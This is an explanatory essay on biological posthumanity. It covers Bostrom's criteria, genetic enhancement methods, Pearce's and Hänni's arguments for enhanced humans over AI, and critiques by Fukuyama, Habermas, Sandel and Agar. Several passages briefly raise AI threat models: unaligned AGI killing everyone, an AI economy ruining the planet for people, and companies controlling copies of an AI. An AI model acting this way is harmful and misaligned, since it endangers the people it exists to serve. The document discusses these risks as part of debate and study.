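# Biological posthumanity: a future of much smarter, longer-lived humans who do not become digital

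## What a biological posthumanity would be

Biological posthumanity is a possible long-term future in which genetics and medicine make people far more intelligent than anyone now alive and let them live for centuries. Their minds would stay in living brains, and they would still have childhoods, go to school, and eventually die. These enhanced humans would be the most capable minds in existence. The main alternative is a future in which the most capable minds run on computers, either as copies of human brains or as artificial intelligence (AI) of some other design.

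### Four futures and six criteria

Novelists, engineers and bioethicists use "posthuman" to mean quite different things. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a numerical definition in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), where he sorted the long-run prospects of the species into four families. In extinction, humanity dies out and leaves no successor. In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and recovers in an endless cycle. In a plateau, technology levels off at or somewhat above its present state, and life goes on much as it is. In posthumanity, the human condition changes radically.

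Bostrom thinks an endless cycle of collapse and a permanent plateau both grow less likely the further ahead one looks. Endless collapse needs a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to kill off the species. A permanent plateau needs something that keeps humanity from ever reaching a posthuman condition. Physical law does not seem to forbid such a condition, and a long series of difficult but feasible steps would only delay it. Humanity could decide to stop, but the decision would have to bind every country and every underground laboratory for tens of thousands of years. By contrast, the chance that extinction has happened at some point can only rise with time, and the same is true of posthumanity.

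The argument is reasonable, but any kind of posthumanity would make its conclusion true. A sceptic has to show that biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI will all fail to produce posthumans. An advocate of the biological path has the much more specific task of showing that biotechnology will produce them, and that digital minds will not arrive first or displace them later. Nothing in the four families is relevant to that task.

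A posthuman condition, in Bostrom's sense, is a state of the world with at least one of these features:

- a population above one trillion;
- a life expectancy above 500 years;
- cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum, in a large fraction of the population;
- near-complete control over what the senses take in, for most people most of the time;
- psychological suffering so reduced that it is rare;
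- any other change as large or as deep as one of these.

Bostrom's definition of posthumanity, which he admits is vague and arbitrary, requires only one of its listed features. A trillion ordinary people scattered over the solar system would qualify, because the definition does not require anyone to alter human nature. Biological posthumanity is narrower, since it requires a world to meet the criteria for both lifespan and cognition while its people remain biological. Suffering might also become rarer, but the scenario does not depend on it.

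The lifespan criterion, 500 years, is more than seven times the world average of 67 that Bostrom cited. An adult's chance of dying within a year, called the mortality hazard, climbs steeply with age. Bostrom estimates that people would live about a thousand years on average if they kept the hazard of a 20-year-old. The criterion therefore falls short of immortality, but meeting it would require medicine to stop the hazard from rising with age, or very nearly, which no medicine has yet done.

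### Two standard deviations above the maximum

The cognitive criterion is more demanding than it sounds. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely a trait spreads around its average. On the usual IQ scale the average is 100 and one SD is 15 points, so that about one person in 44 scores above 130. Bostrom does not work out where his threshold lies, but the bell curve supplies an answer. Among N people, the top scorer should stand near the point that only a fraction 1/N of the curve exceeds. For a world of 8 billion that point is the z which solves

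1 − Φ(z) = 1 / 8,000,000,000

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z SD. The solution is about 6.3, which corresponds to an IQ of roughly 195. Two further SD put the threshold near 8.3 SD, a nominal IQ of about 225. Ordinary reproduction would produce such a person about once in 20 quadrillion births, and the present world population is more than two million times smaller than that. It hardly matters whom one counts. If the maximum is to cover the 100 billion or so people who have ever lived, the top scorer moves up only to 6.7 SD and the threshold to about 230.

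No test could confirm that anybody had reached an IQ of 225. An IQ score is a rank. The publisher tests a large sample of people, orders their results within each age group, and maps that order onto the bell curve, so the sample provides no rank for levels that nobody in it reached. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to extend the Wechsler scale for children, one of the standard tests, to a maximum of 210. Of the 2,200 children in its reference sample, 16 had reached 150 on any of the test's composite scores. The bell curve predicts that one child in 20 million has a full-scale IQ of 180 or more. The researchers then tried the extended scale on 108 highly gifted children referred by specialists, and the highest full-scale score was 162. The full-scale norms between 162 and 210 are extrapolated from the bell curve, and 225 is above the scale's maximum.

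Even with a bigger sample, an IQ score would only show how rare a person's ability is, so equal steps in points need not be equal steps in ability. Nobody knows what a person at 225 could do that a person at 195 could not, or whether the gap in ability between them would be larger or smaller than the gap between people at 100 and 130.

"Far smarter" therefore needs another meaning, and the most cautious is that existing abilities become common. Beren (2025) argues in a footnote to *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* that some human genomes have produced the cleverest people in history, so that level is reachable, and that millions of people at that level would change technology and the economy almost as much as an AI takeoff. Such a world would not strictly meet Bostrom's cognitive threshold, because nobody in it would exceed the old maximum, but it might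 meet the sixth criterion if the change were large enough.

For most purposes, it is better to define intelligence by what people can get done. Bostrom, in discussing how intelligence might increase itself, uses the word for all the faculties that bear on developing new technology, including creativity, capacity for work and even skill at writing persuasive funding proposals. By this standard, enhanced humans are far smarter if they settle in a year questions that would take the best present researchers decades, or that those researchers would never settle. We can check this, at least afterward. Disputes about the future are also mostly about what people could achieve, since nobody's prospects depend on an IQ score as such. Geneticists can also ignore tests and count how many standard deviations a genome's predicted endowment is from the average. An IQ of 300 nearly always refers to this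 genetic measure.

### Genes, brains and copies of brains

The prediction takes the form of a polygenic score. Intelligence, like height, depends on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. A genome-wide association study compares the genomes of very many people and estimates how much each variant goes along with more or less of the trait. The score for one person, or one embryo, is then a plain sum:

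S = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

where x is the number of copies of a variant that the genome carries (0, 1 or 2) and β is the estimated effect of one copy. If a variant goes with a gain of 0.02 SD per copy, a genome with two copies gets 0.04 SD for it, and so on down the list. The estimates are correlations, and a variant can earn its place in the sum without anyone's knowing what it does in the brain.

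The sum also assumes that effects keep adding up, however many favourable variants one genome has. That may be roughly true within the range of living people, but beyond that range there is nobody to test it on. Beren mentions scores that would correspond to IQs in the 300s, and warns that they depend heavily on this additive assumption. To forecast that far, one has to hope that the variants don't interact much or know in detail how genes build brains.

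The simplest use of a polygenic score is embryo selection, in which parents using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) have several embryos scored and choose one to implant. The gain is limited by the genetic variants the parents carry and the number of embryos they have. Iterated embryo selection would loosen both limits. Technicians would choose the highest-scoring embryos, grow eggs and sperm from their cells, combine these into new embryos, and repeat the process, completing many generations of breeding in the laboratory before any child is born. This depends on in vitro gametogenesis (IVG), which means making eggs or sperm from other cells, such as skin or stem cells. Editing DNA directly could produce some of the same genetic changes.

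All of these produce germline changes, which are genetic changes in an embryo, egg or sperm that the resulting person carries in every cell and can pass on to children. A somatic change alters some of the cells of a person who is already alive, and is not passed on to children. Treatments that edit a patient's blood stem cells against sickle-cell disease are somatic. Germline change can shape a brain from the start of its development but does nothing for anyone now living, while somatic change could help living adults but would have to work on a brain that has already finished growing. Most proposals for raising intelligence rely on germline change. The people most eager for longer lives would want somatic treatment, or drugs that don't alter genes.

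None of this makes a mind digital. One way to do that would be to scan a particular brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan, and run a model of the whole brain on a computer. Bostrom calls this uploading, and if it worked, the result would have the original's memory and personality. The economist Robin Hanson calls such a mind an em, short for whole brain emulation, and describes a society of them in his book *The Age of Em*.

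An em and an enhanced human might be equally intelligent but would still be very different. An em is a file that could be copied and backed up. Bostrom estimates that copying one would take minutes or hours, that the copy would immediately have all the original's skills, and that better hardware and software might run it thousands or even millions of times faster than a brain. An enhanced human exists only once, thinks at roughly the speed that neurons allow, and has to learn everything from infancy. Beren adds that nobody can pause a living brain at will or return it to an earlier state. Enhancement improves the quality of a single brain without removing any of these limits.

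### A gradual or a sudden ascent

Bostrom describes two routes to a posthuman condition. Technology could grow slowly until humanity eventually reaches that condition, or a period of extremely rapid growth could bring it about abruptly. He calls the abrupt route the singularity hypothesis, though he does not mean "singularity" in a mathematical sense. People who hold the hypothesis usually expect the transition within a few decades, but Bostrom observes that "sudden" and "soon" are separate claims, so an abrupt transition could still be a thousand years away.

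Feedback could make the transition sudden. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than humans at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one, and so on. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge included biological improvement of the human intellect among the possible routes to the same result. In the biological form of the loop, now called the biosingularity, enhanced humans develop the means to enhance the next humans further. But Bostrom notes that the easiest improvements come first, and that the process accelerates only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of the next step.

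Childhood also slows the biological loop. Beren estimates that enhanced children would need at least 20 years to contribute much to science, because most historical geniuses began their major work in their twenties. An em population can complete the same loop in the time it takes to copy software. Biological progress could still be uneven, because iterated selection packs many generations of breeding into the time before a birth. One cohort could differ greatly from its parents, but everyone would then have to wait for that cohort to grow up. Progress would probably come in large jumps a couple of decades apart, which is sudden by historical standards but slow compared with the digital path.

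### Early versions of the idea

The idea is about a century old, and geneticists had it before philosophers did. In *Daedalus; or, Science and the future*, a lecture of 1923, J. B. S. Haldane imagined an undergraduate essay written 150 years later, when fewer than 30 per cent of British children are "born of woman". The rest develop in artificial wombs, from the eggs and sperm of a small and carefully chosen set of ancestors. Through this germline selection, each generation surpasses the last in everything from its music to its honesty. Haldane thought that improving individuals directly, for example through the glands, might achieve as much, though he could only guess how. He expected that once disease was gone, death would become "like sleep" and come to the members of a generation at about the same time, but he did not foresee very long lives.

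Hermann Muller, the American geneticist who later won a Nobel Prize for showing that radiation causes mutations, divided the history of life into three phases in *Out of the Night* (1935): natural selection shapes life, then life reshapes its surroundings, and finally it reshapes its own nature. By the early 1960s he had a plan for a bank of frozen sperm from eminent men. Time reported in *Frozen Fatherhood* that couples might pick their next child's father from a catalogue. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the period's debates, critics asked who would have the authority to choose the germ cells, and many brought up *Brave New World*.

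Aldous Huxley's brother, the biologist Julian Huxley, took the opposite view. His lecture to the Eugenics Society, *Eugenics and Society*, predicted that eugenics would become part of the religion of the future. Two decades later, his essay *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015) proposed its title as the name for the belief that the species can transcend itself, with "man remaining man, but transcending himself". The essay contains almost no genetics, and its proposed methods are education, spiritual training and a better social environment. Later transhumanists kept the word but went back to Haldane and Muller for their methods.

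## The case for a future of enhanced humans

People who hope for a future of enhanced humans give different reasons, from the nature of consciousness to the difficulty of controlling AI, and some of these reasons conflict. The British philosopher David Pearce describes that future most fully in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012).

### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

Pearce expects enhancement to begin in fertility clinics, where parents who can choose among genetic variants will favour clever, healthy and cheerful children. This preference would act as a new selection pressure, raising both intelligence and average mood. The gains would accumulate over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, which Pearce thinks is too slow to be called a biosingularity.

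He expects the sudden part to come from somatic change. He forecasts that later this century, enthusiasts he calls biohackers will edit the genes in their own bodies, starting with single genes and working up to hundreds at a time. They would also use stem cells to grow new neurons, and might even reshape their skulls to make room. Narrow AI, software that handles one kind of task, would simulate the planned edits so that biohackers could revise and retest them before changing any cells. Anyone made smarter by one round of edits would plan the next round better. Most people would use editing programs with simple interfaces, so they would not need to understand the details.

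Pearce uses a mouse experiment to show why he thinks the software matters. In 1999 Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for NR2B, part of a receptor that neurons use in learning. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the experiment might add a variant of another gene, SCN9A, that dulls pain, and would then have to find out what the two changes did together. With hundreds of edits, there would be far more combinations than anyone could test.

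That is also the plan's main weakness. Pearce concedes that randomised trials in long-lived people would take decades and that ethics committees would reject most proposals. He expects biohackers to go ahead anyway, with accidents and personal tragedies. But the process only speeds up if they learn something reliable from each round. Without trials, they would depend on simulations that predict how an altered genome changes an adult brain, and the only way to check those predictions is to wait and see what happens to people.

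Pearce mostly takes the defeat of ageing for granted and writes more about suffering. A person's mood tends to drift back to a baseline after good or bad news. Pearce wants to raise that baseline genetically until the low points of life feel better than the high points do now. Feelings would still rise and fall, because someone who was equally happy about everything would have no reason to avoid being burned.

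Pearce also thinks it is dangerous to leave human nature alone. Men killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, and he regards the same aggressive instincts, now combined with weapons of mass destruction, as a bigger threat to the future of life than rogue AI. His long-term remedy is a much stronger form of mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which people feel pain when they see someone else hurt. He admits that many people would refuse such a change, and that wars might kill a great many people before it spread.

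### Why Pearce expects biological successors

None of this explains why enhanced humans would stay ahead of computers, since Pearce agrees that people can copy, edit and test software far faster than they can change genes. He answers that digital computers are not conscious and never will be to any significant degree.

Pearce's argument against uploading starts from the unity of experience. Different parts of the brain process the colour, edges and motion of a passing bus, yet a person sees one bus. Explaining how this happens is called the binding problem. Pearce argues that connecting separate processors cannot produce this unity. The 1.3 billion people of China, he says, would never merge into one subject of experience, however well they communicated. He thinks a digital computer has no unified experience either, because it carries out separate operations. The same reasoning should apply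 to neurons if they are only separate processors that exchange signals. But people do have unified experience, so Pearce concludes that their brains must do something else. He conjectures that the unity comes from quantum coherence, in which the parts of a physical system behave as a single whole. On this view, a program could at best describe such a state without being in it, so uploading a person would fail.

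Pearce also argues that machines without conscious experience will be less capable. To outdo people at everything, an AI would have to understand pleasure, pain and other minds, and he doubts that anything unconscious could. He therefore expects people to attach AI chips and software to their living brains before AI can replace them.

Pearce acknowledges that this view is not mainstream. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated that heat would destroy large-scale coherence in the brain within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A neuron fires at most about once every five milliseconds, an interval about 50 billion times longer than Tegmark's estimate. Pearce replies that perception could consist of a rapid succession of very brief coherent states, with signals from the senses selecting which ones occur. That may be possible, but he offers no measurement that supports it.

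The main reply comes from functionalists, who hold that a mind depends on how its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Suppose surgeons replaced one neuron with a chip that responded to every signal exactly as the neuron had. The patient would behave as before and report the same experiences. If the surgeons replaced every neuron this way, the result would be a computer that still reported being conscious, for the same reasons the patient had. Functionalists find no step at which experience could have vanished. A working emulation of a brain would reproduce the same pattern of causes, so it may be conscious too. The question remains open. Pearce answers that the chemistry inside each neuron may matter to experience, and that people will only find out by experimenting on themselves.

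Pearce's forecast depends more on his claim about ability than on his claim about consciousness. An em that behaved exactly like an engineer would do an engineer's work whether or not it felt anything. Language models run on ordinary digital hardware, and they already write about pain and infer what people want well enough to make the link between experience and competence seem doubtful. Pearce calls the argument indecisive and warns against underestimating unconscious machines. If he is right about consciousness, a digital civilisation would have nobody in it to enjoy its achievements, which is a strong reason to want the biological path but does not make it more likely.

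### New people in old institutions

Another case for enhancement does not depend on a theory of consciousness. Kaarel Hänni's *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* is a reply to Beren, who thinks it would be harder to make enhanced humans act in everyone's interests than to make AIs do so. Hänni thinks that for at least the next hundred years, making people more capable would be much better than creating AIs smarter than people, which he would ban. He offers each argument as one consideration in favour and does not weigh them against the advantages of AI. He expects similar beings to have similar values and ordinary people to stay employable for a long time, but much of his case is about how society would work.

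Smarter people would be born into an existing society, where they would grow up with parents, go to school, join firms and universities, and take up mathematics or politics where earlier people had left off. They would have a reason to maintain courts and states because they would find them useful, and these institutions also protect everyone else. In Hänni's example, a law against tricking people out of their property would naturally protect the Amish even if lawmakers passed it for the sake of couples whose IVF child was a genius. Affection would help too, because a fairly short chain of people who care about one another would link almost any two humans.

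Hänni's argument assumes that enhanced children will arrive in families, and in numbers that their elders can absorb. Beren describes how a programme could instead use IVG to supply eggs and sperm, and artificial wombs to produce children who had no parents in the usual sense. Beren's rough guess is that each child would cost $100,000, about the present price of IVF with surrogacy. A budget of $1 trillion a year, on the scale of spending on data centres, would then pay for 10 million children annually, about the number born in China. If the sponsor raised them in its own schools, the children might feel little attachment to anyone outside, and after 20 years there would be 200 million of them, easily enough to set up their own institutions. Beren knows of no animal that has developed from fertilisation to birth in an artificial womb, so Hänni's assumption looks safest for the early decades,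 when enhanced children would still need mothers.

Hänni also points out that all humans need much the same surroundings. Software can run in conditions that would kill a person, so an AI economy could ruin the planet for people without harming itself, whereas enhanced humans who poisoned the air would have to breathe it too. Hänni treats climate change as a partial exception. The argument assumes that enhanced people keep ordinary bodies, which he expects only "for now". Shared needs also protect mainly against accidental harm. European settlers had the same biological needs as the people whose land they took, which was one reason they wanted the land. Hänni himself imagines enhanced people building an enormous dome and then polluting or flattening everything outside, killing everyone else. He calls this very bad but says it would still be a human future, which he considers important.

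Hänni is more convincing about the dispersal of power. A company that controls the best AI can run as many copies as its computers allow, and all of them work for the company. Nobody would own enhanced people. They would grow up in different families and countries, with different loyalties, and no single laboratory would control how one generation improved on the last. Hänni assumes that many clinics offer the technology and that no government takes it over. A state with a military breeding programme could break that assumption, as could a sponsor with Beren's trillion dollars. Even then, the state or sponsor would have less control over enhanced people than an AI company has over its AI. Beren complains that people routinely learn the opposite of what authorities teach them, which makes enhanced humans hard to align but also unreliable as a private army.

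Hänni also hopes that change will be slow enough for people to follow. Voters and politicians have a much better idea of what millions of Einsteins would be like than a large population of AIs, and a legislature working at human speed could debate each step before the next arrived. He gives three reasons to expect a slow pace: brains can only grow so large, the present gene pool has a limited number of variants that raise intelligence, and experiments on people are expensive and may be illegal.

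Progress might be faster than that. Iterated embryo selection could deliver most of the available gain in a single generation, so legislators would have years to think but might get only one decision. If adults could edit themselves, as Pearce envisions, there would not even be a delay while children grew up. He and Hänni cannot both get everything they hope for, because an explosion in which people repeatedly rewrite their own brains would deprive governments of the time Hänni wants them to have. Slow biological progress also offers no protection if AI arrives in the meantime, so Hänni's case depends heavily on his ban.

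### What the enhanced would gain

Besides improving safety, enhancement might benefit the people who are enhanced. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) considers whether a posthuman life would be good for the person who lived it, setting aside feasibility, cost, risk and the effects on society. He defines a posthuman here as an individual with at least one central capacity that greatly exceeds anything a person can now reach without new technology. The central capacities he lists are healthspan (the ability to stay healthy, active and productive), cognition and emotion.

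In one survey that Bostrom cites, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. When later asked whether living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking or alcohol, 64% said yes. Because more people wanted a long life when it came with restrictions, Bostrom distrusts such answers and looks instead at what the very old prefer, since they are best placed to judge. Researchers asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 how much of their remaining time they would trade for excellent health. About 41% would give up none of it, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. If sick people in their eighties and nineties value their remaining time that highly, healthy people of the same age should value it even more.

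On cognition, Bostrom observes that talented people seem at least as eager as others to improve their abilities. He imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, paints and musical instruments, and guesses that the most musical would work at least as hard at their music as the others, although nobody would ever pay or praise them. If extra ability is still worth having at the top of the human range, it would be odd if ability beyond that range had no value. Emotions are harder to compare, but a young child cannot see why adults care so much about romantic love, and he suggests that we may be equally unable to see the value of feelings our brains cannot yet produce.

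The evidence about old age is fairly good, but it covers people only up to age 98. In another essay, Bostrom says that if Beethoven and Goethe were still alive, they might have turned into rigid old grumps who talked only about the achievements of their youth, but with youthful health they might also have kept growing as artists. The evidence about talent is weaker. Bostrom admits that it is anecdotal, and that some people may have become highly skilled because they had an unusual desire for the skill to begin with, in which case their desire for more would be poor evidence of what the rest of us would want.

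Bostrom also argues that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive, but germline change would come too late for them, and his readers might have to settle for longer lives. Parents would make the choice for their children, and Bostrom (2005) writes in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that transhumanists think parents should normally have the right to do so.

This argument doesn't favour brains over computers, because an em could have all three capacities. Preferring enhanced humans requires a further reason, such as Pearce's doubts about consciousness or Hänni's argument in *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*. Hänni argues that humanity's descendants would still pursue developed forms of some present projects, such as understanding the world and making families, even if someone who watched videos from a million years ahead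 might find them as baffling as alien AIs. People would also have made each change by their own standards, so a patient viewer could retrace the decisions and might come to see the point of them. Hänni accepts that a series of sensible steps can still go wrong. Ems would inherit human projects too, so Hänni's argument works better against AIs of a wholly new design than against copies of human brains.

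### Smarter people and dangerous technology

Some advocates want enhancement mainly because they fear AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), who works on human intelligence amplification, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that it would lower the risk of extinction. He believes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI smarter than humans, would kill everyone unless somebody first learned how to align it, and he doubts that people alive today can learn how. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he proposes creating many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above the mean. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, so probably nobody alive today has.

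Benson-Tilsen begins with a reversal test, a kind of argument he takes from Bostrom. He thinks that making people less intelligent would not lower the risk of extinction, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest. Raising it would therefore probably help. He admits that this is not a proof. The first step is doubtful, because a world with fewer brilliant engineers might never build AGI.

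Benson-Tilsen's argument about ideas is better. Good results need more understanding than bad ones because fewer actions lead to them. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Good results may also allow fewer attempts. Researchers who just want to build AGI can fail many times and learn from each failure. He thinks that researchers who want to build safe AGI get only one attempt, because a mistake would kill everyone, so they have to work out the answer in advance. Extra intelligence should then help careful people more than reckless ones.

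Enhancement might also weaken the motive for taking the risk of building AGI. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, the usual public case for AGI would be much weaker. Benson-Tilsen adds that if everyone could have enhancement technology, the majority who do not want AGI would be better able to restrain the minority who do. But a company might still build AGI because it hoped for something cheaper and quicker than waiting for enhanced children to grow up.

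Benson-Tilsen collects objections to his own view in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, though he does not believe all of them. The most serious is that enhancement speeds up work held back by a lack of ideas, including exploratory AI research. People can do this research on ordinary computers, where regulators have trouble finding it. Regulation mostly needs patient explanation and time for officials to change their minds, and those officials would be adults born too early to benefit much from enhancement. Enhanced researchers might therefore move faster than the people trying to restrain them. Alignment research would speed up as well, but far fewer people work on it.

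Given this objection, Benson-Tilsen's hope depends on somebody stopping or slowing AGI by other means until enhanced people grow up. He largely accepts this. In *New cause area* he calls a pause or slowdown the top priority and treats enhancement as the eventual way out of the pause. He guesses that achieving enhancement in 40 years instead of 50 would cut the risk of extinction by roughly one percentage point.

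### How the transition would unfold

If this case is right, the transition starts when governments ban AGI but let laboratories and clinics keep narrow AI. Parents who already use embryo selection to avoid disease begin to select for intelligence as well, some a little and some as much as clinics can offer. As the methods improve, children with abilities that are now extremely rare appear in ordinary schools, at first one or two in a district and later several in every class. About two decades after the first strongly enhanced cohort is born, its members start work in laboratories, courts and parliaments, alongside older colleagues who have had time to get used to enhancement.

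Many of the new scientists work on ageing, so people born before enhancement benefit too. Others improve the genetic methods for the next generation or return to the alignment problem. They may solve it, or decide that AGI is too dangerous and keep the ban. Pearce's self-editing becomes practical once biologists understand the adult brain well enough to alter it safely. The pace of change then depends on how far governments can still restrain self-editing. After some centuries, people live for hundreds of years in good health and rarely suffer. Pearce compares the change to growing up, which ends childhood without killing the child. Unenhanced humans could likewise disappear without being killed, once parents stopped having unenhanced children.

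## The case against remaking human nature

Some critics think a future of enhanced humans would be a loss even if, as advocates hope, enhancement is safe, anyone can afford it, and nobody forces it on parents. They disagree about what people would lose: equal rights, authorship of their own lives, the acceptance parents give their children, or the ability to care about what matters to them now.

### Equal rights

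The best-known critic is the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama. His short essay *Transhumanism* (*Foreign Policy*, 2004) starts from the Declaration of Independence. When Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1776 that all men are created equal, he did not include women or black people, and the most serious political fights in American history have been over who is fully human. People slowly came to accept that being human is enough to entitle a person to equal rights. Fukuyama argues that this principle depends on belief in a human essence, which everyone shares and which matters far more than differences in skin colour, beauty or even intelligence. He thinks enhancement would change this essence, so equality might be the first casualty, since enhanced people could claim greater rights than those left behind.

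In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama calls the human essence Factor X and identifies it with a combination of reason, moral choice, emotion and other capacities. Tobey's *What's Really Wrong with Genetic Enhancement* criticises the idea as circular and incomplete. The idea also fits poorly with Fukuyama's second premise. If the essence matters so much more than intelligence, a child who is 15 IQ points cleverer should still have it. Fukuyama's argument requires a change big enough to replace the essence, but he does not say how big that is.

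Ronald Bailey replies in *Transhumanism: The Most Dangerous Idea?* that political equality never rested on biological facts. Slaves and their owners shared the same human nature, and this did nothing to free the slaves. The philosopher Allen Buchanan gives a more exact reply, which *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (Agar, 2012) describes and disputes. Buchanan defines a person as a being who can reason about what to do, hold others to account and be held to account. Everyone who meets this threshold has the same moral status, however well they reason, so a brilliant judge has no more right to life than a slow-witted witness. Enhanced and unenhanced people would therefore have equal moral status.

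Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, thinks there could be another, higher threshold of moral status. He compares moral status to a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Small differences between students in the intermediate class don't matter, but a large enough improvement moves a student up. All living people might be in one class only because they are so alike. Buchanan asks what the higher status would consist of, and Agar answers that people below it could not expect to know. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the main steps of the proof. Likewise, anyone who really understood the higher kind of reasoning would already be capable of it.

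Agar calls beings with this higher status post-persons and thinks it would be wrong to risk creating them. Most people accept that in an extreme emergency it could be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a town. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggests it might be wrong to sacrifice a post-person even to save a town of ordinary people. Post-persons' needs would therefore take precedence over ours, and Agar points out that nobody has a duty to create such needs.

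Agar admits that our inability to describe a higher moral status is equally consistent with there being none. His argument is more worrying as a prediction about politics. He thinks that if sincere, much cleverer beings told us they had a higher status, we should defer to them, as a moderately good student defers to a mathematician. Enhanced people might wrongly make that claim, and nobody else could check their reasoning. Buchanan may well be right that everyone would still be morally equal, but his theory would protect ordinary people only if the enhanced accepted it.

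Fukuyama also argues that good and bad traits are connected. Without aggression, he says, people could not defend themselves, and without jealousy they would never feel love. Changing one important trait therefore changes many others, with results that nobody can predict. In *Sorry Our Souls Just Died* (2002), an excerpt from his book, he adds that human nature limits which political regimes are possible, so changing it could undermine liberal democracy. He thinks biotechnology will be harder to control than nuclear weapons, which were obviously dangerous from the start. A drug could obviously relieve depression, for example, while dulling creativity in a way that few people notice.

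Buchanan replies in *Human nature and enhancement* that human nature contains bad characteristics as well as good ones, and that there is no reason to think removing some of the bad would endanger the good so much that we should never try. We would also keep our ability to judge what is good, because we already use a conception of the good to evaluate human nature. This refutes the idea that human nature is beyond criticism, but leaves open whether a particular change is safe. Some people are loving without being very jealous, which suggests that the two traits can be separated, but nobody knows how far. Fukuyama's warning applies best to proposals like Pearce's plan to alter aggression, pain and mood all at once.

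### Choosing a child's traits

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas is more concerned with the designed child than with society. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he argues that free and equal people must be able to see themselves as the sole authors of their lives, which they can do only if nobody else decided what they would naturally be like. If parents choose a child's genes for a purpose, he argues, the child cannot see their life as entirely their own and can never be on equal terms with the people who designed them. A child whose parents push them towards the piano can argue, rebel and give it up, but a child cannot undo their parents' choice of genes. Habermas makes an exception for preventing severe disease, because he thinks we can assume that the child would have agreed.

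Sandel, an American political philosopher, also opposes enhancement but rejects this kind of argument. In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) points out that nobody chooses their own genes, and that children whose parents don't design them get theirs by chance. The argument also doesn't explain what is wrong with adults enhancing themselves. Habermas can reply that genes set by chance don't reflect anyone's plans for the child. But Bostrom argues in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that people whose parents chose their genes would have as much choice over their lives as anyone else, and perhaps more, because health and intelligence give people more options overall. Habermas has a good case against parents who select for a particular career, but a much weaker one against parents who select for general intelligence.

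Sandel objects to the attitude of parents who choose their children's traits. He argues that good parents love children whose qualities they did not choose, and so learn what the theologian William F. May calls "openness to the unbidden". Choosing a child's traits, he says, expresses a drive for mastery, which leaves less and less room for that openness. He concludes that enhancement would damage the relationship between parent and child even if it did not harm the child.

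Sandel expects the damage to spread beyond families. The more people can choose, the more they can be held responsible for. A basketball coach can now blame a player for standing in the wrong place, and might one day blame him for being too short. Sandel also expects solidarity to weaken. People buy health insurance because they do not know who will fall ill, and if genetic tests could tell them, the healthy would leave and everyone else would pay more. Sandel thinks successful people have a similar reason to share their wealth, because their talents are a matter of luck. If people came to see talent as an achievement, they might feel they owed nothing to anyone.

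This last step is doubtful, because enhanced children would not have earned their genes any more than other children do and could easily see them as a gift from their parents. Sandel's point about blame is stronger. Once most parents select against a disability, people may blame those who do not for their child's condition. How much openness would disappear depends on the method. Parents who choose among a handful of their own embryos still leave much about their child to chance, but they would leave far less if a clinic could write a genome to order.

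One objection to Sandel's argument is that parents already shape their children with tutors, piano lessons and tennis camps. Sandel agrees that genetic enhancement is similar to this, and concludes that high-pressure parenting is wrong too. He accepts medicine because healing lets a child's natural capacities flourish. His position is consistent, but ambitious parents would have to give up much more than genetic engineering to follow it.

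### Losing touch with ordinary human life

Agar also argues from what people value. He favours moderate enhancement, which would bring people to levels within or close to the present human range, and rejects radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond it. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, gives Agar's benchmarks as the intellect of Albert Einstein, the speed of Usain Bolt, and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. A future that met Bostrom's criteria for both cognition and lifespan would involve radical enhancement of both.

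Agar argues that the worth of many experiences depends on what kind of being has them. Radically enhanced people, in his view, would be so different from us that friendships, projects and achievements we rightly value might mean little to them. Someone who chose radical enhancement would therefore give up much of what they care about for things they cannot yet care about. An amateur runner can watch Usain Bolt and imagine running that well, but nobody can identify in that way with a person who runs like a cheetah. Agar thinks that if we fully understood radical enhancement, we would prefer to stay much as we are.

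Pearce's comparison with growing up suggests that a deep change of values need not be a loss. But children grow up among adults who have already made that change, while the first radically enhanced people would have nobody to consult. Blackford adds that enhancement would change the standards by which people later judged it. He thinks we can only decide by our present values, which include some willingness to let them change, and he recommends proceeding gradually. Agar's argument applies mainly to adults who alter themselves. People with germline enhancements would never have had ordinary values to lose, so any loss would fall on the relatives and culture they grew away from.

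The neuroscientist Erik Hoel worries about that larger loss in his 2022 essay *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*. His premises are that human ethics cannot guide us in judging societies that are no longer human, and that humanness has moral value of its own, apart from happiness. He uses the second premise to explain why *Brave New World* describes a dystopia although its characters are content. He concludes that keeping humanity human should be a central aim for the long-term future, alongside preventing extinction. As a rough check, he proposes a Shakespeare Test of whether a future civilisation would still contain things that Shakespeare wrote about and whether its people could still appreciate the plays.

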